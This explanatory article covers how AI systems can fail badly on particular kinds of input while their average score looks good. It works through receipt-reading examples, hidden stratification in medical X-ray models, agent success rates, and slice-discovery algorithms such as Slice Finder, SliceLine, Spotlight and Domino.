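# Finding the kinds of input on which an AI system fails when its average score looks good

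## What a blind spot is and how an average score hides it

Developers usually test an AI system by running it on a fixed collection of examples and reporting its average score. A model that gets 924 of 1,000 examples right scores 92.4%, but this score doesn't show how the 76 mistakes are distributed. They may be spread evenly across the collection, or most of them may be on one kind of example that the model nearly always gets wrong. A *blind spot* is a describable kind of input on which a model does markedly worse than on comparable inputs.

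Medical imaging supplied some of the clearest early cases, because the patients a program fails on can be the ones it is supposed to help. The problem extends beyond small, specialised models. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the most capable current models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Researchers look for blind spots by searching attributes recorded for each example, grouping similar examples, sorting benchmark questions by the skill they need, or examining the features active inside the model when it fails.

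### Slices, gaps and coherence

An *evaluation set* is a set of examples for testing a model, together with the right answers or another marking standard. The *per-example score* is the model's result on one example, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The main reported score is usually the average of these.

A *slice* is any subset of the evaluation set, whether or not the model fails on it. All the geometry problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, are a slice, and so are fifty examples chosen at random. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post about one search method, reserves it for examples that share a characteristic. The broader sense is more useful because a search algorithm can easily return examples that have nothing in common.

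In an invented example, a company tests a model that reads the total from photographs of shop receipts. The evaluation set has 1,000 photographs, 960 of printed receipts and 40 of handwritten ones, but nobody has recorded which is which. The model reads 95% of the printed receipts correctly and 30% of the handwritten ones.

The *performance gap* is the average score on a stated comparison set minus the average score on the slice. The gap for handwriting is 65 points against the printed receipts and 62.4 points against the whole set, whose average is 92.4%. Either figure is fine as long as the writer names the comparison set. The difference between the two figures grows with the size of the slice, because a larger slice lowers the whole-set average more. For a slice that takes up half the evaluation set, the gap against the whole set is half the gap against the rest.

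To be a blind spot, a slice needs *coherence* as well as a gap between its score and the average. Coherence is the degree to which the examples in a slice share one describable property. "Handwritten receipts" is coherent because a stranger who heard the description could photograph twenty more. If we grouped the model's 76 mistakes into a slice, its score would be 0%, which is the largest possible gap. But that slice lacks coherence, and it is useless because we already knew the model got those examples wrong.

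The word "comparable" matters in the definition because any model will score worse on the hardest questions in a test than on the rest, which is uninformative. The comparison should therefore be with inputs that are alike in other respects, which takes some care when groups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of models that read mammograms, examined several patient and image characteristics together for this reason. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk that a model would miss an abnormality even after the analysis allowed for breast density, race and age. Density had no significant link with misses, but it did affect false alarms. Dense tissue could therefore count as a blind spot or not, depending on which kind of error the per-example score records.

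Two other sorts of failure are easy to confuse with a blind spot. One is plain scattered error. Suppose a rival model also scores 92.4% on the receipts, but its 76 mistakes have nothing to do with handwriting. One would then expect about three of them among the 40 handwritten receipts, where the first model makes 28. The averages are identical, and only the count inside the group separates the two models. (The expected three is itself only an average. Look at enough groups of 40 and some will contain six or seven mistakes by chance.)

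The other is the single odd failure, such as a model misreading one receipt photographed through a wet plastic bag. The model scores 0% on a slice containing only that photograph, but one example can't show whether it fails on all wet plastic or whether the photograph had some quirk that will never recur. Testing the model on twenty more photographs of receipts in wet bags would help a lot in telling which.

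### The arithmetic of averages

The receipt model gets 912 of the 960 printed receipts right (95%) and 12 of the 40 handwritten ones (30%), for an average of 92.4%. If engineers raised its accuracy on handwritten receipts to 95% too, it would get 26 more right. Someone who writes receipts by hand would see the failure rate fall from 70% to 5%, but the average would rise only 2.6 points, to 95.0%. A developer might get the same gain from a small improvement on printed receipts.

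In general, let w be the slice's share of the evaluation set, a the average score on everything else, and b the average score on the slice. The overall average A is then

A = (1 − w)a + wb = a − w(a − b).

The term in brackets on the right is the performance gap between the blind spot and the rest of the set. A blind spot therefore lowers the average score by its gap times its share of the set, which here is 65 points times 0.04, or 2.6 points. If the share were half as large, the same gap would lower the average by only 1.3 points.

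By the same formula, a model with a worse blind spot can rank higher. Suppose a second model reads 98% of the printed receipts and none of the handwritten ones. Its average is 0.96 × 98%, or 94.1%. This is 1.7 points higher than the first model's average, so a buyer who looked only at the averages would choose the second model.

Whether that choice is a mistake depends on how much handwriting the buyer photographs. The second model ranks higher on a set with 4% handwriting. If w is the share of handwriting, the first model's average is 95 − 65w and the second's is 98 − 98w, so they tie when w is one eleventh, about 9%. A firm with more handwriting than that would do better with the first model. At 40% handwriting, the first scores 69% and the second 58.8%.

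A group with share w can fail completely while the average stays as high as 1 − w, which is the value of A in the formula when b is zero and a is one. For example, a model can score 99% overall and get every example wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the set.

Run the other way, the same reasoning gives the worst that an average allows. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a slice with share w can't score lower than 1 − (1 − A)/w, or zero where that comes out negative. The lowest score arises when all the lost marks fall inside the slice. For an average of 92.4%:

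| Slice's share of the set | Examples out of 1,000 | Lowest score the average allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 0% |
| 7.6% | 76 | 0% |
| 10% | 100 | 24% |
| 20% | 200 | 62% |
| 50% | 500 | 84.8% |

With an overall score of 92.4%, the system can't perform very badly on any half of the evaluation set, but the average guarantees nothing about small groups. A bigger test with the same mix doesn't change this. With 100,000 receipts instead of 1,000, the average is more precise, but w is still 0.04, so the bound is the same. The bigger test does include 4,000 handwritten receipts, which is enough to measure performance on that group very well if someone scores them separately.

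### Finding a group that nobody recorded

Separating them is easy if the file has a column that marks handwriting. Often there is no such column, and someone has to find the group before measuring it.

Many methods for finding blind spots start from embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an example, arranged so that similar examples lie close together. The embedding of a photograph might be the few hundred numbers that one layer of a neural network produces when given that photograph. Two handwritten receipts should get similar lists, and a printed receipt a rather different one. *Clustering* means sorting the examples into groups by closeness. In k-means, one of the simplest clustering algorithms, the computer picks k provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its examples, and repeats the last two steps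 until the groups stop changing. Someone can then compute the average score in each group and look at the worst. But closeness depends on which features the network picked up on, so the groups may well separate receipts by the colour of the table underneath rather than by whether they are handwritten.

The full procedure usually has four stages. First, an algorithm or a person reading through the errors proposes groups of examples with low scores. An algorithm that does this without being told which groups to check is called a *slice discovery method*. Second, a person or program describes what the examples in a group have in common. Third, someone checks whether the model fails on inputs that fit the description, preferably with a *held-out check*, which measures the model's performance on examples from the slice that weren't used to find it. The last stage is to explain the failure, which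 generally requires an experiment.

Domino, the method in the Stanford AI Lab post, covers the first two stages. It places images and pieces of text in one shared embedding space, looks for regions where errors are concentrated, and describes each region with the nearest text. When the researchers used it to examine how well a standard image classifier detected cars, two of the slices it returned were photographs taken from inside a car and photographs of racing cars. The post treats these as hypotheses about what the model struggles with, which is appropriate because nobody has checked them. How much a gap matters depends on the model's use as well as the gap's size. The post points out that a self-driving car company might not care about pictures of car interiors, while a broadcaster with the rights to Formula 1 would care a lot about racing cars.

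### Hidden stratification in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied diagnostic labels that each cover several different things. The label "lung cancer", for example, includes solid and subsolid tumours, at the centre of the lung and at its edge. They call the presence of such unrecognised subsets hidden stratification, and say it may affect both model performance and patient outcomes. They looked for these subsets in three ways, using X-ray collections for which a radiologist could supply the missing labels.

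The most thorough way to find blind spots is schema completion, which means deciding in advance which subclasses matter and labeling every test case accordingly. Schema completion revealed blind spots in a model that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays. The model's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the usual summary measure, was 0.994, which is close to perfect. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing gets 0.5. The model's sensitivity, the share of real fractures that it caught, was 0.981 overall, but it fell to 0.911 on cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and to 0.900 on fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle.

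Those drops are easier to judge as counts of missed fractures. At a sensitivity of 0.981, the model missed about 12 of the 643 fractures in the test set, and about seven of those were among the 81 cervical fractures. An eighth of the cases therefore accounted for more than half of the misses. Results for small groups need more caution. Sensitivity was also below average, at 0.957, for the 29 subtrochanteric fractures, which are a little further down the bone, but that figure rests on roughly one miss, and chance alone could easily produce it. Subtle fractures are hard to see by definition, so some loss of sensitivity there is expected. Before calling it a blind spot of the model, one would want to know how well radiologists do on the same 38 images.

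The researchers also used schema completion on MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". They trained a model on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for abnormal images that showed metal hardware, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases and hardware only 11%, so the labels are a likelier cause of the low score than rarity. A radiologist's review showed that the original labels had marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. A model trained on such labels learns that joint disease is often "normal". The researchers thought this gap was unlikely to matter clinically, since degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

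Their most worrying result came from the second of their methods, error auditing, in which a person looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. They used CXR14, a collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist who reviewed an existing model's errors noticed that many of the X-rays in which it missed a pneumothorax showed no chest drain.

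A chest drain is a tube that lets the trapped air out. It is the common treatment, so a patient with a drain is a patient whose collapsed lung a doctor has already found. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible:

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of the model's positive calls that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
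| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with the published result that this model reproduced. Four fifths of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so treated patients dominated the overall figure. But the patients an automatic detector could help are those whose collapsed lung nobody has spotted, and they don't have drains. This is the receipt buyer's problem with more at stake, because patients without drains made up only a fifth of the pneumothoraces in the test but would make up nearly all of those where the detector is useful.

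An 80/20 mixture of the subclass AUCs, 0.94 and 0.77, measured against the same negative cases, would give 0.906 rather than 0.87, so the subclass and overall figures must come from somewhat different sets of cases. The radiologist also seems to have spotted the pattern and measured it on the same test images, so this wasn't a held-out check. Still, a difference of 0.17 in AUC with a plain medical rationale is hard to put down to luck. The pattern is consistent with the model having learned to look for the tube, though the subgroup scores alone don't prove that.

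For their third method, the researchers tested whether clustering could find the same groups without a radiologist. They ran k-means on the model's internal features for all the test images under one label, with k from two to five. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. This worked well on the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, a difference that a person comparing the two would easily notice. The method failed on MURA. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and joint disease in 12% and 8%. The clusters barely differed in joint disease even though that group had a large and real gap in AUC.

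Each approach can miss blind spots. Schema completion can't reveal a subclass that the experts didn't think of, and labelling every imaginable subclass is impossible in practice. Error auditing depends on the auditor noticing a failing group, which is least likely when the group is rare. Clustering works only where the failing group is separate from the rest in the model's features, and a person must still look at each cluster and work out what it represents.

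### The pneumothorax reply

Two years later, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a different product had the same weakness. Their paper, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, examined a commercial chest X-ray program from Annalise.ai. Seah, the lead author, was affiliated with the company, and Oakden-Rayner was a co-author.

They used 2,557 X-ray studies in which three specialist chest radiologists had determined who had a pneumothorax. They counted simple pneumothorax separately from tension pneumothorax, in which the contents of the middle of the chest have shifted to the other side. They tested the program on four subgroups in which a helpful cue was missing or the image was harder to read: patients with no drain, patients with no fractures, patients with no air under the skin, and patients who weren't upright. They decided in advance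 to treat an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant.

The program's overall AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, and it did not do meaningfully worse in any of the eight comparisons. For tension pneumothorax, it did slightly better on patients without drains. Seah and colleagues sensibly discount that difference, because there were only 49 tension cases in all and a few of them could have changed the result.

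Their explanation is that the developers had trained the program on labels for 124 findings, including chest drains. A network that learns drains as a separate finding should be less likely to treat them as a sign of collapsed lung. The largest drop, still within the margin, came in patients who weren't upright, and posture was the only one of the four characteristics that the training labels left out. This fits the explanation, but it is suggestive at best, because the researchers say a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. Testing the explanation would require training the same network with and without the extra labels, which no one did.

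The study is good evidence about drains and weaker evidence about blind spots in general. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and a margin of 0.05 is wide for a program this accurate. At an AUC of 0.981, the program ranks a healthy case above a diseased one 1.9% of the time. At 0.931 it would do so 6.9% of the time, more than three times as often, and the difference would still not exceed the margin. The actual drops must have been smaller than that, since the whole confidence interval had to stay within the margin. But "no meaningful drop" here only means "no drop as large as 0.05", and the researchers acknowledge that they may have had too little data to detect subtle differences.

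The two studies are compatible, and together they show that a blind spot belongs to a particular model, not to a kind of image. Untreated pneumothorax was a blind spot for a network trained on 14 coarse labels but not, as far as 65 simple and 39 tension cases without drains can show, for one trained on 124 labels. A buyer can't infer either result from the overall score or from a study of another product. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, lists hidden stratification among the main reasons such systems fall short and recommends that developers report sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, with confidence intervals. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that this requires keeping the information that identifies the subgroups.

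### The success rates of OpenAI's research agents

Large language models that work as agents, carrying out many-step tasks on a computer, show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

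The 46% covers a different set of tasks from the 79% and the 25%, so those two figures aren't parts of it. The 46% is for tasks in one band of length in October only, while the other two are for kinds of work between 1 August and 18 October, with no length band. Subtracting 25 from 46 therefore doesn't give a useful measure of a performance gap.

The 79% and the 25% do come from the same period, and the 54-point gap is a real difference between two slices. It is less clear whether serving code is a blind spot. If those tasks tend to be longer than monitoring jobs, length alone would explain some of the gap, since the agents' success rate in October was lower, at 35%, on tasks of four to eight hours. A fair test would compare serving code with other programming tasks of similar length.

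The 46% was up from 23% in March, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed in the meantime, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise. A change in the mix can raise the average even if the agent doesn't improve. For example, an agent whose success rates stay at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on serving jobs averages 52% if researchers give it equal numbers of each. If they learn from experience and make four jobs in five monitoring, the average rises to 68.2%.

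Success rates also depend on how outcomes are judged. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, describes the method the company used before updating it for November. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If uncertain outcomes are more common in one kind of work than in another, leaving them out will shift the two success rates by different amounts. The September chart of success over time also omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. That is a sensible guard against noise, but applying the same rule to kinds of work would remove the rarest tasks from the chart, and an average can hide a complete failure in a group that small.

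## Searching for failing groups among recorded attributes

The easiest place to look for failing groups is among the attributes already recorded for each example, such as a patient's age, the device that took a photograph, or the language or type of a question. A program can compute the model's score for each group of examples that share a value. It can also combine attributes, which matters because a model may do well on handwriting and on photographs from old phones but fail on handwriting photographed with an old phone.

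The number of possible groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 single-attribute groups, 1,125 two-attribute groups (45 pairs of attributes times 25 pairs of values) and 15,000 three-attribute groups. In a set of 1,000 examples, the average three-attribute group would contain only eight examples. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) calculate in *Divisi* that 100 attributes with two values each allow over 1.3 million groups of up to three attributes. Anyone designing a search must therefore choose which groups to check and how to rank them.

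Two well-known algorithms, Slice Finder and SliceLine, make these choices differently. This invented table of 20 receipts, five of which a model misreads, is small enough to work through both by hand:

| Receipts | Number | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Printed, new phone | 8 | 1 |
| Printed, old phone | 6 | 0 |
| Handwritten, new phone | 2 | 0 |
| Handwritten, old phone | 4 | 4 |

### Slice Finder

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, which looks for groups that are large, easy to describe and clearly worse than the rest. The user chooses k, the number of groups to return, and T, the smallest effect size worth reporting. The effect size of a slice is

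φ = √2 × (L − L′) / √(σ² + σ′²).

Here L is the average loss on the slice, L′ is the average loss on all the other examples, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the individual losses in those two groups. A loss measures the error on one example. For the receipts, it is 1 for a misreading and 0 otherwise. The formula divides the gap between the two averages by the typical spread of the losses, so an effect size of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

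The model misreads 4 of the 6 handwritten receipts (0.667) and 1 of the 14 printed ones (0.071). Because each loss is 0 or 1, the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, which gives 0.222 and 0.066. The effect size is therefore 1.414 × 0.595 / 0.537, or 1.57. The effect size for old phones against new ones is 0.74.

Slice Finder works from general groups to specific ones. It computes the effect size of every single-attribute group and queues those that reach T, sorted by group size and then by effect size, largest first. It then tests each for statistical significance, with a correction for the number of tests, and stops as soon as k groups have passed. If fewer than k pass, it adds one more attribute to the groups that fell short and repeats the process. It does not search the subgroups of any group it has already returned.

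Suppose T is 0.8, which a common rule of thumb counts as a large effect. Old phones fall short, while handwriting goes forward and passes the test at the 5% level. If k is 1, the search is over. Even with a larger k, Slice Finder would never check handwritten receipts from old phones, because they lie inside a group it has already reported. Yet they account for every error in that group. (The model read both handwritten receipts from new phones correctly, though two is far too few to clear new phones.)

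The rule is sensible, since a short description is easier to act on and a large group matters more to the overall score. But Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis point out in *Looking for Trouble* that a group's error rate doesn't determine the error rates of the groups inside it. They examined COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the US on their risk of reoffending. Its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it had labelled high-risk, was 8.8% overall and 15.0% for African-American men. Within that group, the rate was 26.7% for men with more than three prior offences and 9.7% for those with none. A search that stopped at the larger group would miss this difference. Their tool, DivExplorer, checks every group above a minimum size.

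Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Because the model's true blind spots were unknown, they planted failures by picking groups at random and flipping each correct answer in them with 50% probability. The search described above recovered the affected examples more accurately than a version based on a decision tree, which can't return overlapping groups. Both did better than k-means clustering. The search also worked well with less data. On 1/128 of the records, it had a relative accuracy of 0.88, measured against its results on the full set. These experiments are evidence that the search can find large planted failures, but they don't measure how often it reports false ones, because they treated every slice as statistically significant.

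### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder's refusal to look inside a reported group may hide the most interesting failures. They replace the ordering and the thresholds with a single score:

score = α × (e / ē − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / s − 1).

Here e is the average error on the slice, ē is the average error on the whole set, n is the number of examples in the set, and s is the number in the slice. The left-hand term raises the score as the slice's average error increases, and the right-hand term lowers it as the slice gets smaller. The user sets the balance between them with α, a number between 0 and 1. The whole set always scores zero, and the algorithm returns the slices with the highest positive scores.

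With α at 0.95, the value in most of their experiments, handwritten receipts score 0.95 × (0.667/0.25 − 1) − 0.05 × (20/6 − 1), or 1.47. The two methods compare as follows:

| Group | Size | Error rate | Effect size | SliceLine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 14 | 7% | −1.57 | −0.70 |
| New phone | 10 | 10% | −0.74 | −0.62 |
| Old phone | 10 | 40% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten | 6 | 67% | 1.57 | 1.47 |
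| Handwritten, old phone | 4 | 100% | 5.48 | 2.65 |

SliceLine puts handwritten receipts from old phones at the top. Slice Finder would never compute the 5.48.

Only values of α above 0.5 are useful. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe 0.5 as balanced and make it the default in their pseudocode, but at that value the formula reduces to half of n/s times (the slice's share of all errors − 1). That share cannot exceed 1, so no score can be positive and the search returns nothing.

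SliceLine can search inside every group because it rules out most combinations without counting them. Adding an attribute can only remove examples, so a combination can't be larger, or contain more total error, than any broader group that contains it. The error *rate* can still rise, so the algorithm considers every size the combination could have, assumes the most error possible at that size, and takes the highest resulting score as an upper bound. It discards the combination, and everything narrower, if the bound is zero or less or doesn't beat the scores of the groups already on the list. It also discards any combination that must be smaller than a minimum size.

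In this example, a user asks SliceLine for one group of at least four receipts. Printed receipts contain only one error, so printed receipts from old phones contain at most one. One error in four receipts is 25%, the average error rate, and the size penalty lowers the bound on the score to −0.2. The same bound rules out both printed and handwritten receipts from new phones. Handwritten receipts from old phones could contain four errors in four receipts, which would score 2.65. That is higher than 1.47, so SliceLine has to count only this one of the four combinations.

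Sagadeeva and Boehm mostly measured speed. On the census data that Slice Finder had used, their main version never took more than 68 seconds. On a day of online advertising records with 192 million rows, it checked combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes. Where many attributes were strongly correlated, the pruning worked less well and they had to stop at combinations of three or four. Their results show that an exact search is practical at this scale, but they didn't test whether the groups it finds are real failures. One dataset had no labels, so they had to make them up.

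### One failure, several groups

Both algorithms allow groups to overlap, so they can return one failure under several names. Slice Finder's top five groups on the census data show this clearly:

| Group | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married, living with a civilian spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

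Husbands and wives together number 13,869, almost as many as the married people, so the top three of the five entries are very probably one group. The list is ordered by size first, which puts the two strongest effects at the bottom, and a user who asked for three groups would not have seen them.

The same thing happens with language models. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that required finding a code in a set of linked tables. The model got 65% wrong when the path from a project to its code took three lookups, and 7.5% wrong when it took one. Six recorded properties passed the researchers' checks, and five of them involved the long path, alone or combined with another property, such as an indirectly worded question. Repantis and colleagues rightly treat the five as one pattern. When they ran SliceLine on the same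 results, it also returned long-path groups, with error rates of 88% and 95%.

Software can remove some of the repetition. According to its page on the Python package index, DivExplorer can drop a longer description when a shorter version of it has nearly the same error rate. This wouldn't merge "married" with "husband", because neither description contains the other. A person has to compare the groups' members. Divisi, a tool that Sivaraman and colleagues built for exploring groups, includes a map that shows which groups share examples.

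### What a minimum size rules out

A minimum group size makes the search faster and avoids conclusions from a handful of examples, but it also means the search misses smaller groups. SliceLine's default minimum is 32 examples or 1% of the set, whichever is larger, which would exclude the 29 subtrochanteric fractures in the hip X-ray study. In the advertising records, 1% is about 1.9 million rows, and only 209 of 75.6 million attribute values were common enough to qualify. At that setting, SliceLine would not report a failure on a million rows that share a value.

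The size penalty in the score can exclude even more groups. Suppose a model has an overall error rate of 30% but gets every example wrong in a group making up 2% of the set. With α at 0.95, the group scores 0.95 × (1/0.3 − 1) − 0.05 × 49, or −0.23. Because the score is negative, SliceLine won't return the group, even though it is twice the minimum size.

How an analyst divides numerical attributes into ranges affects which failing groups the search can find. Pastor and colleagues prove that if you split a group into finer ranges, at least one part differs from the average at least as much as the whole group did. In the COMPAS data, splitting "more than three prior offences" revealed a larger gap for people with more than seven. But finer ranges contain fewer people, so the worst part may fall below the minimum group size.

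Lowering the minimum makes the search take longer, because many more combinations then qualify. Divisi reduces the work by sampling examples, 100 by default, and checking only groups that contain at least one of them. On reviews with 2,000 attributes, it was up to 100 times faster than an exhaustive search. However, it misses some groups, more often small ones.

### When nobody recorded the property

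The main limit of all these searches is that they can describe failures only by recorded attributes, so, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes, the right categories have to be present in the data. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) sorted language models' mistakes by school subject and curriculum standard. It adds that finding no bad group among the labels shows only that the labels don't match the failures.

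When the attribute that defines a failing group isn't recorded, a related attribute sometimes gives a faint signal. Suppose the 1,000 receipts from the earlier example have a column for the type of shop but none for handwriting, and that 30 of the 40 handwritten receipts are among the 100 from market stalls. Accuracy is then 75.5% on stalls and 94.3% elsewhere. The search finds this 19-point gap between stalls and other shops, but misses the 65-point gap between handwritten and other receipts. If the same share of receipts were handwritten at every type of shop, the shop column would give no signal.

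*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues at the 2025 MICCAI medical imaging conference, compared groups based on recorded attributes with groups found by a clustering algorithm. It used one model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another that detects malignant skin lesions. The recorded attributes missed the worst groups in both image collections. On the X-rays, clustering found groups with accuracy below 60%, while no group based on the recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other diseases, had accuracy that low. On the skin images, clustering found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with 5% accuracy.

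These gaps are weaker evidence of hidden failing groups than they appear, because the clustering used the model's predictions as well as the images. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, gives exact figures for the X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across recorded groups and from 0.61 to 0.92 across discovered ones. But the group at 0.61 consisted almost entirely of images that the model had called positive. The model's overall accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 58% of all its positive calls were right, so that group may not be a distinct kind of image. The same may be true of the skin group, since 5% accuracy there means that the model called nearly every lesion malignant.

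The better evidence comes from failures that researchers planted in the 2025 study. They added two marks to the X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and made each more common in images of enlarged hearts, so that a model could learn to rely on them. They treated the lines as recorded and the tag as unrecorded. At all three strengths they tested for the link between the marks and enlarged hearts, comparing images with and without lines missed the much larger gaps in performance that the tag caused. Clustering found those gaps without information about either mark.

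The follow-up also found a plausible natural case. Its second-worst group, with an accuracy of 0.76, contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers needed separate labels to identify pacemakers, and these covered only 200 of the 22,281 test images. Two other groups had similar recorded attributes, but the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The two groups probably differ in some unrecorded way that Bissoto and colleagues couldn't identify.

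One remedy for a missing attribute is to add it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use a language model to label every example by a criterion that the user writes in plain words. This would quickly separate handwritten receipts from printed ones, but only if someone thought to ask about handwriting.

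## Finding failing groups by clustering embeddings

Clustering embeddings can find a failing group even when nobody has recorded or thought of the property that defines it. But an algorithm such as k-means doesn't use the model's scores, so the groups it finds may not be ones on which the model fails. For example, it may separate receipts on dark tables from receipts on light tables, even if the model reads both equally well.

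Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) report in *Domino* that adding each example's loss to its embedding as one more number before clustering often fails, probably because the other numbers outweigh the loss. Suppose an embedding has 512 numbers and two photographs differ by 0.2 in each of them. The squared distance between them is 512 × 0.04, or about 20.5. If the loss is 0 for the photograph the model gets right and 1 for the one it gets wrong, including the loss adds only 1 to that.

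### Spotlight

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, give up on dividing the whole set into clusters. Their algorithm searches for one region of the embedding where the average loss is high. For each example i it needs the loss ℓᵢ and the activations xᵢ of the network's last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network uses to compute its answer. A spotlight is a soft-edged ball that gives each example a weight

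kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

Here μ is the centre of the ball, ‖xᵢ − μ‖ is the example's distance from it, and τ sets how narrow the ball is. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, while keeping the total weight above a minimum S. Without the minimum, the ball could shrink onto the single worst example. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the examples for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it just highlighted and searches again.

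In a sample of 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first region Spotlight returned consisted of reviews in Spanish. The model being tested, a sentiment classifier trained only on English, consistently called them negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed this, because nearly all of those with the highest losses were mislabeled, such as complaints with a four- or five-star rating. On photographs of faces, Spotlight found that side views, young children and shadowed faces were difficult for a gender classifier.

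The chest X-ray results were less useful. d’Eon and colleagues recognised two patterns, a letter R at the side of the image and very high contrast, but both were also easy to spot among the individual images with high losses. They couldn't judge the other groups because they had no training in radiology.

They also compared Spotlight with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points. They used 3,000 images from 60 narrow categories and planted a failure in each of 600 runs by scrambling the labels of one category. Spotlight typically scored about 0.7 on F1, a measure that is high only if the returned group contains most of the planted examples and little else. The mixture model sometimes did as well, but its clusters varied widely in size and many scored much lower. The test was fairly generous to the mixture model, since the researchers set the number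 of clusters to 60, matching the number of categories.

### Domino

Domino, the method that found the slices of car interiors and racing cars, also uses a mixture model but includes the errors in it. For photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its description similar embeddings. Domino therefore needs only the audited model's predictions, not its internal activity.

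Domino assumes that every example belongs to one cluster, and that each cluster has its own typical embeddings, correct labels and predictions. It looks for the clusters that maximise

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Vⱼ) · pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ · p̂ⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ.

- i runs over the examples and j over the clusters.
- πⱼ is the share of all examples that belong to cluster j.
- zᵢ is the embedding of example i, and N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Vⱼ) is the height at zᵢ of a bell curve with centre μⱼ and spread Vⱼ.
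- yᵢ is the correct label, and pⱼ(yᵢ) is the share of cluster j with that label.
- ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, and p̂ⱼ(ŷᵢ) is the share of cluster j with that prediction.
- γ is the weight on labels and predictions relative to embeddings.
- φ stands for everything the algorithm has to estimate, namely π, μ, V, p and p̂ for every cluster.

Much like k-means, the algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each example belongs to each cluster and updating the clusters to match. Because the formula treats labels and predictions separately, the algorithm tends to put false positives and false negatives in different clusters.

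A cluster of correct answers can fit this formula just as well as a cluster of errors. Domino therefore fits 25 clusters and returns those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of correct labels. A cluster made up of equal numbers of false positives and false negatives would score zero under this rule, even though every answer in it was wrong, because its predictions and labels would have the same mix. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each one from examples that share a label and a prediction.

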